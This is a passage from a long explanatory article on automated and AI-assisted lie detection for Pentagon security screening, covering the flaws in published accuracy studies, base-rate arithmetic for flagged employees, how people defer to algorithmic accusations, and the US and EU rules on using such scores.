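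The team also tried adding information beyond the body's responses, including the weather, magnetic storms, the person's job and the examiner's identity, and most of it helped to predict the verdict. Failure rates differed between cities, so the team worried that the program might be using the weather to identify the city where a test took place. They left out weather and the examiner's identity but kept age, sex and job, so two employees with identical charts could get different scores because one was older.

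Confessions are also flawed as labels, because many come from people who have already failed the test. In the earlier example of 100 guilty suspects, the confirmed cases would include only the 30 who failed and then confessed. A program trained on those cases would have no examples of guilty people who passed, so it could not learn what the examiner had missed. Testing it on more confessions would not reveal this problem.

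Researchers avoid both difficulties by staging the lies. Heo and Hwang recruited 92 volunteers, aged 19 to 27, to pose as office cleaners. Half stole a ring from a desk drawer and then denied it in a polygraph test. All the volunteers would earn the most money if they convinced the examiner. The researchers knew who was lying, but the stakes were low, so a program that learns from such volunteers may misread employees who fear for their careers.

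### A nearly perfect result

Heo and Hwang compared their network with two established programs, PolyScore and OSS-3, on 78 of the volunteers. The percentages in the table are calculated from their counts.

| Program | Right | Wrong | Inconclusive | Right, out of all tests | Right, leaving out inconclusives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyScore | 32 | 11 | 35 | 41% | 74% |
| OSS-3 | 52 | 25 | 1 | 67% | 68% |
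| New network | 77 | 0 | 1 | 99% | 100% |

There are good reasons to doubt that this result would hold up in the field. If it did, it would resolve most complaints about the polygraph's accuracy.

The main problem is how Heo and Hwang tested the network. They had nine question pairs from each of 78 people, 702 in all. They divided the pairs into ten parts, trained the network on nine parts and tested it on the tenth, then repeated the process until every part had served as the test. They don't mention keeping all of one person's pairs in the same part. If they divided the pairs at random, then when the network was tested on a pair, it had usually trained on about seven of that person's other eight, all with the same correct label. It could have done well by recognising the person's pulse or breathing, without learning anything about lying.

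*Cross-Modality Investigation on WESAD Stress Classification* (2025), a study of stress rather than lying, used a stricter test. The researchers repeatedly trained a model on everyone except one person, then tested it on that person. With one type of signal, accuracy was only about 61 per cent. People differ in their resting heart rate, sweating and breathing, so a model trained on someone's normal readings has a large advantage when it assesses that person. The Pentagon's software would usually lack this advantage, because most of the people it assessed would not be in its training data.

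The older programs were also at a disadvantage, because the network had trained on recordings from the same experiment. Heo and Hwang had dropped 13 recordings with too much movement. An agency would have to repeat those tests or call them inconclusive. Counting them as inconclusive would lower the network's success rate to 77 out of 91, or 85 per cent.

The sample was also small. Even if the testing had been flawless, a program that made no mistakes on 36 truthful people could still wrongly flag up to about 8 per cent of truthful people, by the usual statistical standard. An agency that screens thousands of employees would need a far larger trial to rule out an error rate that high.

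Small samples also encourage overfitting, in which a program learns chance patterns in its training data. The Sberbank program used 600 features of the bodily signals, and its first version had only 261 deceptive verdicts to learn from. With so many features, some will match the verdicts by chance. MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) describes a more extreme case, Silent Talker, a British system that looks for lies in facial movements. One published study of the system had a training group of 32 people. Janet Rothwell, who helped build an early version, said it broke down if the person being tested wore glasses.

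More recent work suggests that faces are particularly difficult to use as training data. *MuDD* (2026), which introduced a new collection of recordings for deception research, reports that one person's face may change noticeably during a lie while another's barely moves. Sweat reactions were more consistent from person to person, so the researchers used skin readings to guide the training of a system that would later work without touching anyone. The Pentagon could do the same with its cameras, but it would first need a large set of recordings made with both kinds of sensor.

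### The handheld lie detector of 2008

The Pentagon has previously given automated scoring to people who were not polygraph examiners. In 2008 it was preparing to issue a handheld device called the Preliminary Credibility Assessment Screening System (PCASS) for use in Afghanistan. PCASS displayed red for deceptive, green for truthful and yellow for inconclusive.

Pentagon officials told their superiors that PCASS was 82 to 90 per cent accurate. In *Pentagon May Issue Pocket Lie Detectors to Afghan Soldiers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) cited an msnbc.com investigation which found that the researchers had left out the yellow results. With those included, he wrote, accuracy in three Pentagon-funded tests fell to between 63 and 79 per cent.

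A reader who commented on Schneier's post quoted a set of results that shows how this happens. Out of every 100 liars, 86 got red, 12 yellow and 2 green. Out of every 100 truthful people, 50 got green, 42 yellow and 8 red. The device was therefore right about 86 + 50 = 136 people and wrong about 10. Leaving out the 54 yellows gives 136 ÷ 146, or 93 per cent. Including them gives 136 ÷ 200, or 68 per cent. (The 93 per cent is slightly above the Pentagon's range, so these counts may come from a different tally.)

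The 93 per cent figure doesn't show that half the truthful people in this example were not cleared. Inconclusive results aren't errors, and a cautious program should sometimes give them, but leaving them out can also change which program looks better. In Heo and Hwang's experiment, PolyScore does better than OSS-3 if inconclusive results are left out and much worse if they are counted.

Donald Krapohl, who ran the project, defended PCASS in remarks quoted by another of Schneier's readers, arguing that even 60 per cent accuracy would be better than what soldiers were already doing. That could be true if soldiers treated the colour as one clue among several. But the device could leave them worse off if they stopped cross-checking people's stories because the screen was green.

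### An attempt at a common test

Developers usually choose their own volunteers, questions and rules for counting, so their accuracy figures are hard to compare. To help with this, IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, held a contest for better evaluation methods, called the Credibility Assessment Standardized Evaluation (CASE) challenge. When announcing the contest in 2018, IARPA acknowledged that there were no standardised and rigorous tests of such tools, according to AFCEA's *IARPA Issues Two Technology Challenges*.

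HeroX reported that the CASE challenge drew 27 entries, ranging from a variation on a party game to procedures that used neural networks. A party game has some merit as a test because players have their own reasons to lie well and the organisers can still find out who lied. The finalists presented their ideas in Washington in July 2019, and a team captained by Taylan Sen won, according to HeroX. No agency is publicly known to have adopted the winning method as a standard, so DCSA has no obvious independent test to apply to Polygraph Next.

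### What people do with a machine's accusation

If DCSA chooses a decision aid, leaving the verdict to the examiner will protect employees only if examiners can tell when the software is wrong.

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, studied how ordinary people respond to such advice. They collected true and false written statements about people's weekend plans and trained a program to tell them apart. It was right 67 per cent of the time, but it leaned towards suspicion: it caught 81 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 47 per cent of the true statements.

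The researchers then asked 2,040 people to judge one statement each, with a bonus for a correct answer. Without the program, participants accused the writer of lying only 19 per cent of the time, although they knew that half the statements were false. When everyone saw the program's verdict, accusations rose to 30 per cent. When the program called a statement a lie, only 40 per cent of participants accepted its verdict.

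In another group, participants could pay five pence to see the program's verdict, and about a third did. When the verdict was that a statement was a lie, 85 per cent of these people made the accusation. They do not seem to have been more suspicious by nature, because in a group where people could ask for the verdict but did not receive it, those who asked were not clearly more likely to accuse anyone than those who didn't.

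People who want a machine's assessment therefore seem much more willing to act on it. An examiner whose agency has bought the system, and who consults it on a difficult case, may resemble the people who paid. But examiners are trained and have spent two hours with the person, so they may also trust their own judgment more. No known public study has tested federal examiners with a program like this.

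Rejecting the program's advice also reduces accuracy. People who saw its verdict automatically were right 56 per cent of the time, and those who bought it 58 per cent, both well below the program's 67 per cent. *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (2020) found that accuracy fell sharply when people could overrule a program, because their own judgments were no better than chance. The title of a later study, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), describes a similar finding.

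If the software is better than the Pentagon's examiners, letting them overrule it will often make the results worse, but if it isn't, examiners who defer to it will spread its mistakes. Examiners also have a personal reason to defer when the software flags someone. Clearing that person could end an examiner's career if the person turns out to be a spy, while the mistake of failing an honest employee will probably never come to light.

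The Sberbank team hid the program's score from the examiner who ran the test, which kept the examiner's verdict independent. This is nearly the opposite of the live display that DIU requested for Polygraph+. When the program and the examiner disagreed, another examiner would review the recording. But the reviewer can only check the charts again, and if the charts are misleading because an honest person was frightened, the reviewer may well agree with the software.

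### Language models as judges of lies

Sternstein reported that DCSA says its polygraph research does not include large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The published evidence supports leaving them out.

Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth. They varied the length of the recordings, the share of liars and the personality the model adopted, and collected more than 19,000 judgments. The model did best on statements about friends, judging 57.7 per cent of them correctly.

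The model did much worse with interrogations. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports a study in which it correctly identified 85.8 per cent of the lies but only 19.5 per cent of the truths. It called most people liars, and with equal numbers of liars and truthful people, its overall accuracy would be about 53 per cent. In interviews where human judges had exceeded 70 per cent, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9 per cent when the share of liars was realistic.

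Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model from 2024, and far stronger ones have since replaced it, so these figures are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. But *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, a follow-up from August 2026, did not find much improvement when it gave several language models written accounts of psychological theories about lying and asked them to apply the theories. Overall accuracy was 54.6 per cent, ranging from 50.9 to 58.8 per cent depending on the theory.

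The theories had a much larger effect on how suspicious the models were. The models called 32 per cent of statements true when given a theory that tells judges to look for details others could verify, and 88 per cent when given one that says people normally believe each other. An agency could therefore change how many employees such a system flagged as lying just by rewriting its instructions, with little change in how often it was right.

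DCSA's statement is more compatible with smaller programs that search transcripts for signs of deception. Von Schenk and colleagues built roughly this kind of program using BERT, an early Google language model that classifies text and doesn't hold conversations. It was 67 per cent accurate, better than the human judges, but it was trained on hundreds of statements about weekend plans and tested on more of them. Nobody has shown publicly that such a program would do as well on an employee's account of a meeting with a foreign official.

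## How many truthful employees a screening test would flag

Even software that scored charts better than any examiner could flag far more honest employees than liars, because so few people in a screening programme are lying about anything serious. Three numbers determine how often a flag, meaning a result that marks someone as deceptive, is correct:

- the detection rate, *s*, is the share of liars whom the test flags;
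- the false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of truthful people whom it flags;
- the base rate, *p*, is the share of the people tested who are lying.

Out of everyone tested, a share *sp* are liars with a flag and a share *f*(1 − *p*) are truthful people with a flag. The share of flagged people who are lying is therefore:

*sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a test flags 80 per cent of liars and 16 per cent of truthful people. Among 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, it would flag 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones, so 83 per cent of its flags would be correct. Among 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, it would flag 8 spies and about 1,600 loyal employees, so only 0.5 per cent of its flags would be correct. The test's error rates are the same in both groups, but the base rate, the share of people who are guilty, is 500 times lower among the employees. Many papers introducing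 automated lie detectors for screening leave out the base rate, according to *Advancing the Assessment of Automated Deception Detection Systems*.

### The National Research Council's 10,000 employees

Both groups come from the National Research Council's 2003 review. The table gives its results for the employees, assuming an accuracy index of 0.90.

| Threshold set to catch | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass | Failures who are spies |
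|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 | 0.5% |
| 50% of spies | 5 | 340 | 5 | 9,650 | 1.4% |
| 20% of spies | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 | 4.9% |

The rows add up correctly, but the review has two small discrepancies elsewhere. The top row implies about 200 false flags for each spy caught, whereas an appendix gives 208, apparently because the table uses a rounded false-positive rate. The Council also writes that the test in the bottom row is right in 9,959 cases, but that is the number of people who pass, including eight spies. The test is right in 9,953 cases (2 + 9,951), which is still 99.5 per cent. Passing everyone without a test would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but would catch no spies.

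An index of 0.90 is generous, since the median in laboratory studies was 0.86 and accuracy is probably lower in real screening. The Council calculated that with an index of 0.80, catching eight of the ten spies would mean flagging about 3,600 loyal employees.

### The same arithmetic at the Pentagon's scale

The Pentagon gave about 43,000 polygraph tests in 2010–11. The table treats these as tests of 43,000 different people. It also includes a group of 50, about the number tested in the Joint Staff leak inquiry. The number of liars and both error rates are assumed.

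| People tested | Liars (assumed) | Detection rate (assumed) | False-positive rate (assumed) | Liars flagged | Truthful people flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43,000 | 43 | 85% | 15% | 37 | 6,444 | 0.6% |
| 43,000 | 43 | 95% | 5% | 41 | 2,148 | 1.9% |
| 50 | 1 | 85% | 15% | 0.85 on average | 7.35 on average | 10% |

These assumptions favour the test. On the bell-curve model the Council used, rates of 85 and 15 per cent correspond to an accuracy index of about 0.93, and rates of 95 and 5 per cent to about 0.99. A test with the higher accuracy would flag about 4,300 fewer truthful people, but more than 98 per cent of the remaining flags would still be wrong.

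For half of all flags to be correct, the test would have to flag as many liars as truthful people, which requires a false-positive rate of *f* = *sp* ÷ (1 − *p*). With one liar per 1,000 people (*p*) and a detection rate (*s*) of 85 per cent, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.085 per cent, or one truthful person in about 1,175. To show that the rate is that low by the usual statistical standard, evaluators would have to test about 3,500 truthful people without a false flag.

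The leak inquiry is a much easier setting. With one leaker among 50 people, a false-positive rate of 1.7 per cent would be enough for half the flags to be correct. Even at 15 per cent, a flag raises the chance that a particular officer is the leaker from 2 per cent to about 10 per cent. That could help investigators decide whom to look at first, but about nine in ten flagged officers would still be innocent. The result also depends on how many of the 50 leaked, which investigators don't know. If five had, about 39 per cent of flags would be correct, and if the leaker worked elsewhere, every flag would be wrong.

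### Where to set the threshold

The Pentagon can avoid flagging thousands of honest people by requiring a stronger reaction before it fails anyone, and it seems to have done so. The National Research Council cited a 2001 Pentagon report in which only 290 of 8,784 people tested, about 3 per cent, showed a significant response or provided substantive information.

This leniency lets more spies through. The Council calculated that a programme flagging 3 per cent of people, nearly all of them truthful, would catch 48 per cent of serious violators if its accuracy index were 0.90 and 25 per cent if it were 0.80. If 43 of 43,000 people were lying, a programme with an index of 0.80 would flag about 1,290 people, catching 11 liars and missing 32.

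The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Wrongly rejecting an applicant for an easily filled job does less harm than sidelining an experienced nuclear physicist, and missing a spy does more harm when the job gives access to more sensitive secrets. Researchers can estimate the error rates, but officials have to decide how many false accusations they will accept to catch one more spy.

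Human examiners don't all apply the same threshold. The Council described an experiment in which six experienced examiners read the same charts from 30 people, half of them innocent, and rated their confidence that each was guilty. If all six had failed people at the same point on the rating scale, the most cautious would have failed 27 per cent of the innocent people and the least cautious 76 per cent. Software would apply one threshold to everyone, but DCSA would have to choose it and has not said publicly what it would be.

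### When the defenders' replies work

Defenders can object that examiners ask about much more than spying. Employees are far more likely to hide a foreign contact or tell a spouse something classified than to spy. In the table, only the assumed share of employees who are lying varies. Each row uses 43,000 people, a detection rate of 85 per cent and a false-positive rate of 15 per cent.

| Share who are lying | Liars flagged | Truthful people flagged | Flags that are correct |
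|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37 | 6,444 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 366 | 6,386 | 5% |
| 10% | 3,655 | 5,805 | 39% |
| 15% | 5,483 | 5,483 | 50% |

The reply therefore works if about one employee in seven is lying about conduct the agency wants to know about. Even then, the test would be no better at finding spies, who would be a tiny minority of the people it correctly flagged.

Some officials have switched between these two aims when judging their results. The National Research Council reported that 85 of the first 2,000 people tested in the Department of Energy's screening programme showed a significant response, and that the department cleared all of them after they admitted minor infractions. If the aim was to find serious breaches, all 85 were false positives, unless someone was hiding something worse. Some officials counted them as successes because each person had admitted something. But the Council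 had often heard that almost everyone with a clearance has committed a minor infraction. If so, the test missed minor infractions by most of the other 1,915 people.

Another reply is that a flag only starts an investigation. Screening this way works well if investigators can establish the truth by other means. If one employee in 1,000 is lying, and the test flags 85 per cent of liars and 15 per cent of truthful employees, investigators would need to examine about 6,500 people instead of 43,000, and those 6,500 would include 37 of the 43 liars. At 20 hours per case, this would take about 72 full-time investigators a year. That much work might be justified to find 37 serious security risks.

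But investigators often have no way to check a denial. The Council understood that follow-up at the Department of Energy almost always cleared people unless they had confessed during the test. Such a process would eventually clear most honest employees, but it would also clear any spy who did not confess. It can also be slow. A commission on FBI security, cited by the Council, found that the CIA had once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers in effect suspended, sometimes for years.

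A second test can help a great deal if its errors are independent, meaning that truthful people who fail the first test are no more likely than other truthful people to fail the second. If the agency flags only people who fail both, the detection rates multiply and so do the false-positive rates, as the Council explained. Two tests that each catch 85 per cent of liars and flag 15 per cent of truthful people would together catch 0.85 × 0.85 = 72 per cent of liars and flag 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25 per cent of truthful people. Among the 43,000, that means flagging 31 liars and 967 truthful people, so 3 per cent of flags would be correct. Four independent tests would be needed to make half the flags correct, but about half the liars would pass at least one of them and so avoid being flagged.

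Repeating the polygraph is unlikely to provide that independence, because someone who feared a false accusation the first time may fear it even more the second. If 80 per cent of the wrongly flagged people failed again, 5,155 of them would still be flagged. Even if all 37 liars also failed again, only 0.7 per cent of flags would be correct. A camera that measured the same fear would have much the same problem.

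Different evidence would help more, especially if investigators used it before the polygraph. Suppose computer logs showed that only ten of the 50 people in the leak inquiry had opened the document, and the leaker was one of them. Testing only those ten would raise the share of correct flags from 10 per cent to about 39 per cent.

Testing fewer people reduces the number of false flags, but each flag is just as likely to be wrong unless the agency has grounds for thinking the people it tests are more likely than other employees to be spies. The Department of Energy cut the number of employees subject to testing from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–07, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At a false-positive rate of 15 per cent, going from 20,000 people to 2,500 would reduce false flags from about 3,000 to 375.

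### The liar who passes

Passing a polygraph does not rule out that an employee is a spy, although the National Research Council found a widespread belief among polygraph and counterintelligence officials that it "cleared" a person of suspicion. In the council's example, one in 1,000 employees tested is a spy. Among those who pass, the figure is one in about 1,245 at the most lenient threshold and one in about 4,200 at the strictest. A pass is therefore more reassuring at the strictest threshold, but that threshold also fails many more honest employees.

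Some of the polygraph's defenders agree that a pass adds little information in screening. In *Information Gain of Psychophysiological Detection of Deception in Forensic and Screening Settings*, Honts and Schweinle (2009) measured how much a result adds to what someone could predict from the base rate alone. They strongly supported using the polygraph in criminal cases, but found that in screening, where few people are guilty, only "deceptive" results were informative. Honts and Handler's *Information Gain of the Relevant-Irrelevant Test* found that, with one method used in federal security screening, even deceptive results added no significant information beyond the judgments of professionals working without a polygraph.

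Ana Montes passed a polygraph while spying for Cuba. Cuban intelligence recruited her in late 1984, and she worked as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency from 1985 until her arrest in September 2001, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). She took the agency's counterintelligence polygraph in March 1994 and passed "seemingly with flying colors", the retired agency investigator Scott Carmichael wrote in a book quoted in AntiPolygraph.org's *Ignoring Science After Cuban Spy Ana Belen Montes Beat the Polygraph*.

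The Miami Herald reported that critics believed polygraphs lured counterintelligence units into a false sense of security. The Montes case fits that worry, but it is hard to say how much her 1994 polygraph result protected her, because she was also a highly regarded analyst who had received a certificate of distinction from the deputy director of central intelligence.

Montes had trained in Cuba to beat the polygraph before she joined the agency, according to the AntiPolygraph.org article. Such training could make a pass even less informative than the calculations above suggest. If a test flagged 85 per cent of untrained liars, but only 15 per cent of trained spies and 15 per cent of truthful people, a trained spy would be as likely to pass as an honest employee.

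The Inspector General recommended that the Pentagon keep counterintelligence polygraph charts for at least 35 years. DCSA could run new scoring software on the charts of people later exposed as spies and count how many it would have caught, although there would be very few such charts.

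## What the rules allow a score to be used for

Most employees whom a screening test flags will be honest, so it matters what officials may do to them. Security officials argue that access to secrets is a privilege, and that the government may guard it with imperfect tools because one spy can do so much damage. Critics reply that people who lose access often lose their careers too, and that a career should not depend on a score nobody has validated.

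American rules allow agencies to test almost anyone who handles important secrets, but not to take away a clearance because of a polygraph result alone. That restriction has gaps, and it may not cover every machine the Pentagon is considering.

### Whom the government may test

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from giving lie detector tests. Its definition of a lie detector includes any similar device used to give an opinion on someone's honesty, so it probably covers cameras and eye trackers. A private firm investigating a theft may sometimes ask a suspect to take a polygraph, but it can't dismiss the person based on the results alone.

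The act exempts federal, state and local governments as employers, so the Pentagon may test its own workforce with a machine that an American bank may not use on its tellers. The act also lets federal agencies test defence contractors' staff for counterintelligence purposes.

A separate section of the U.S. Code authorises the Pentagon's counterintelligence polygraphs. It covers military and civilian staff, contractors and applicants whose duties involve top secret information or certain other sensitive work, and it allows random retesting. Examiners must have the person's consent, give notice of the test's purpose and explain the right to consult a lawyer. The same law requires continuing research on polygraph instruments and "analytic methods", which gives Polygraph Next a legal basis as research.

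But Congress included no rule in that section on what officials may do with a bad result. The main limits come from executive directives, which the executive branch can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

The Pentagon's rules are stricter for leak investigations than for screening. The Department of Defense's *Polygraph and Credibility Assessment (PCA) Procedures* (2010), as amended in March 2020, require investigators to do three things before testing someone in a leak case. They must interview the person, have a reasonable belief that the person was involved in the leak or knows about it, and try other methods as thoroughly as circumstances permit. It is hard to see how investigators could have met that standard for each of about 50 people on the Joint Staff. They may have treated the tests as random screening, which requires no suspicion, but the Pentagon has not publicly explained which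 rules it applied.

### What the courts will and won't review

In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution permits the military to exclude polygraph evidence from courts-martial. An airman accused of using methamphetamine had wanted to show that he passed an Air Force polygraph, but a military rule of evidence excluded all polygraph results. The Court upheld the rule, noting the lack of consensus that such evidence is reliable. AP summarised the case less exactly, as a ruling that polygraphs are inadmissible in military justice.

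The rule does not exclude otherwise admissible statements that people make during the test. If an officer failed the test in the leak inquiry and then confessed, a prosecutor couldn't show a court-martial the score but could use the confession.

Clearance decisions work differently because they aren't made in court. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had denied a clearance to a labourer at a submarine base, largely because of his criminal record, and then removed him from his job. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the Supreme Court's majority that no one has a "right" to a security clearance. The Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether its security judgment was right.

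*Egan* supports the security officials' side, but it concerned a criminal record, which anyone could verify. Deferring to officials' judgment about a conviction does not mean endorsing a machine's guess that someone lied. In practice the effect is similar, because an employee who thinks the machine was wrong will seldom find an outside judge willing to reconsider the clearance decision. Employees can still try to bring constitutional claims, though courts have disagreed about how far *Egan* allows them.

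### The ban on acting on a result alone

The most important protection is one sentence in *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (2017), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets the criteria for clearances across the government. Officials may not take adverse action under those criteria "solely on the basis of polygraph examination technical calls" without "adjudicatively significant information". A technical call is the verdict drawn from the polygraph charts. Adjudicatively significant information is anything that counts under the criteria, such as an undisclosed debt or a hidden foreign contact.

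Earlier versions of the criteria never mentioned the polygraph, according to ClearanceJobs' *New Security Clearance Criteria Released* (2017). ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Must Clarify Polygraph Policy* (2018) described the sentence as a government-wide ban on denying or revoking clearances this way.

The ban has at least three limits. The first is that it applies only to decisions based "solely" on a chart, so it doesn't cover a bad chart combined with a small admission. Under the directive, officials must also resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

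Agencies can also treat a person's behaviour during the test as evidence. ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020), which governs polygraphs in clearance vetting, allows agencies to make an adverse decision about someone who refuses a test without reasonable cause or deliberately fails to cooperate. Non-cooperation includes "confirmed polygraph countermeasures", such as controlled breathing meant to distort the charts. An algorithm trained to spot countermeasures could therefore let officials get around the ban. They could not revoke a clearance solely because the algorithm labelled an odd breathing pattern "deceptive", but they could if it labelled the same pattern a countermeasure and an official confirmed it. The directive does not define what confirmation requires.

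The ban covers only clearance decisions. The Pentagon's instruction also restricts adverse decisions on employment and assignments, with exceptions for people who refuse a screening test or can't resolve its questions. A result can still do harm without a formal decision. O'Neill, the former CIA officer, wrote in Defense One (2025) that results "often serve as a filter" and can stall an application.

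### Whether an algorithm's score is a polygraph result

Directive 4 restricts the use of polygraph results and Directive 2 authorises polygraph tests, but neither mentions eye tracking or automated credibility scores. Biometric Update concluded that an agency using such scores in clearance decisions would act outside ODNI's explicit authority, in a "policy gray zone". It noted that ODNI issued a separate directive when it wanted agencies to consider social media. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's archived *Security Executive Agent Policy Guidance* page lists that directive, but none of the page's first five entries covers biometric scores.

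When Biometric Update asked whether new guidance was coming, a DCSA spokesperson referred the question to ODNI. No new directive on the subject is known to be public.

The Pentagon's instruction makes the polygraph "the only authorized PCA technology for screening of U.S. persons" (PCA stands for polygraph and credibility assessment), with an exception for approved research. Researchers could therefore test EyeDetect, the commercial eye tracker, on volunteers, but officials could not use it to screen American employees. Biometric Update is right that explicit authority is missing, but "gray zone" understates the Pentagon's restriction.

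DCSA's answer was also incomplete. ODNI decides what counts in a clearance decision, but the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence and security decides which lie-detection technologies the department may use, and could approve a new one without waiting for ODNI. Under the instruction, NCCA, the Pentagon's polygraph centre, should recommend a technology only after "validated independent research", field testing and lessons learned have supported its accuracy. That requirement sets no minimum accuracy. The instruction needs updating in any case, because it still puts the Defense Intelligence Agency in charge of NCCA, which DCSA took over in 2021.

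How a score may be used depends heavily on whether officials class the new system as a polygraph. Directive 2 uses the word without defining it. The 1988 act defines a polygraph as an instrument that continuously records at least cardiovascular, breathing and skin-conductance patterns, but the act exempts the Pentagon. The table applies the current rules to three possible designs.

| Design | Is it a polygraph? | May the Pentagon screen US staff with it now? | Does the ban in Directive 4 cover its score? |
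|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sensors with software scoring | Almost certainly | Yes, if NCCA's curriculum includes the scoring method | Almost certainly |
| Cameras measuring pulse, breathing and sweating | Arguable | Only if officials class it as a polygraph or approve it separately | Arguable |
| Eye tracker alone | Probably not | No | Not by its wording |

If Polygraph Next counts as a polygraph, the Pentagon already has authority to use it and employees already have some protection from its score. If it doesn't, the Pentagon needs a new approval, and the ban on acting on polygraph results might not apply. Employees would be worst off if the Pentagon approved the system as a new kind of credibility assessment and ODNI didn't change the wording of Directive 4. That could happen by oversight, because the Pentagon's official definition of credibility assessment already includes "potential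 techniques", as FAS reported in 2007.

Even with ordinary sensors, a percentage could not be the official result, because the instruction limits Pentagon examiners to the fixed verdicts described earlier. Someone would have to decide which scores count as a significant response.

### From a flagged score to a lost clearance

Suppose the Pentagon has approved Polygraph Next as a polygraph, and an analyst with top secret access has to take a routine screening test.

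The analyst signs a consent form and may stop the test at any time. This consent is limited, because an analyst who refuses can lose access to the secrets the job requires. The examiner also has to explain the instrument and say whether a camera is recording, which makes covert screening hard to justify.

The software flags the question about foreign contacts. The examiner decides first, and interviews the analyst about the flag. The quality-control reviewer decides next, and the reviewer's opinion makes the result official. Both may be reluctant to overrule the software, for the reasons given earlier, and the instruction does not require either to form an opinion before seeing its score.

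If the result stands, security officials decide whether it raises a significant question about the analyst's access. If they decide it does, they must offer another test. If the question remains unresolved after that test, the analyst may face a counterintelligence investigation. The head of the analyst's organisation may also suspend access after finding in writing that continued access poses an unacceptable risk.

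The analyst can appeal against the suspension within 30 days to the head of the same organisation, whose decision is final. The instruction forbids officials to base a later adverse action even partly on the suspension, but its section on suspensions doesn't limit their length.

The outcome depends largely on what the analyst has said. If the analyst admitted nothing and investigators find nothing, officials can't revoke the clearance on the result alone. But if the analyst, trying to explain the flag in the interview, mentioned two unreported dinners with a foreign diplomat, trained officials called adjudicators will weigh the dinners against everything else they know about the analyst. They might decide the dinners were harmless or revoke the clearance.

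The analyst can challenge a revocation more fully than a suspension. Executive Order 12968, which sets the minimum procedures under Directive 4, normally gives the analyst written reasons, access to the documents behind the decision, the right to hire a lawyer, a chance to reply and appear in person, and an appeal to a panel of at least three people. An agency head can withhold these procedures if they would endanger national security. If the analyst is then fired for lacking a clearance, *Egan* prevents the employees' appeals board from reviewing whether the revocation was justified.

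None of these rules gives the analyst a right to inspect the algorithm, its training data or its error rates. The order entitles the analyst to documents only as far as public-records and privacy laws allow, and those laws protect classified material and, in many cases, trade secrets. The score might not even be among the documents, because the official reason for the revocation would be the dinners. The analyst could contest every fact in the case without getting a ruling on whether the score was right.

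In Defense News, Sternstein reported criticism from national security lawyers, scientists and AI auditors, who argued that scanning speech, voices and faces for deception lacks scientific backing, will compound errors and may violate civil liberties in a field where people have few such rights. DCSA has since ruled out voice and facial analysis, but errors could still compound without them. The analyst's case involved neither, and a mistaken flag still led to a harder interview, where the analyst made an admission that ended their career.

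Security officials can fairly reply that the dinners were real, that the analyst should have reported them, and that people make the final decision, since Directive 4 leaves eligibility to trained adjudicators. DCSA describes its use of AI in background checks in similar terms. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who said in June 2026 that the agency wanted AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then pass them up to a human. A flag on one question is a small decision of this kind, but it determined which part of the analyst's life people examined.

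The rules also work badly if officials argue about them after the test. At CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, the acting director reportedly did not pass a polygraph, and a dispute followed over whether he should have taken one. Dan Meyer, a security clearance lawyer, told Federal News Network that employees faced accusations and the director came to look like the victim of a wrongful test. Meyer thought that the job should determine who takes a polygraph, with no special exceptions, and that officials should have settled the question before the test.

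### The European Union's rules

The European Union regulates lie detectors by purpose, so what counts as a polygraph matters less there. Its AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk when police, border or asylum authorities use them "as polygraphs or similar tools". The Act does not ban these systems, though national law may. Suppliers will have to document how such a system works, test its accuracy and design it for human oversight. A person seriously affected by a decision based on the system's output will be able to ask for an explanation of its role, which the Pentagon's analyst could not demand. These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

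The act's rules are stricter for workplaces. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Whether the ban covers lie detection is debatable. A system that reports fear or stress plainly infers an emotion. A supplier could argue that deception is not an emotion, although a lie detector may infer deception from bodily signs of emotion.

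But the act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European defence ministry could screen its staff with a machine like Polygraph Next without meeting any of these requirements, if its own country's law allowed it.
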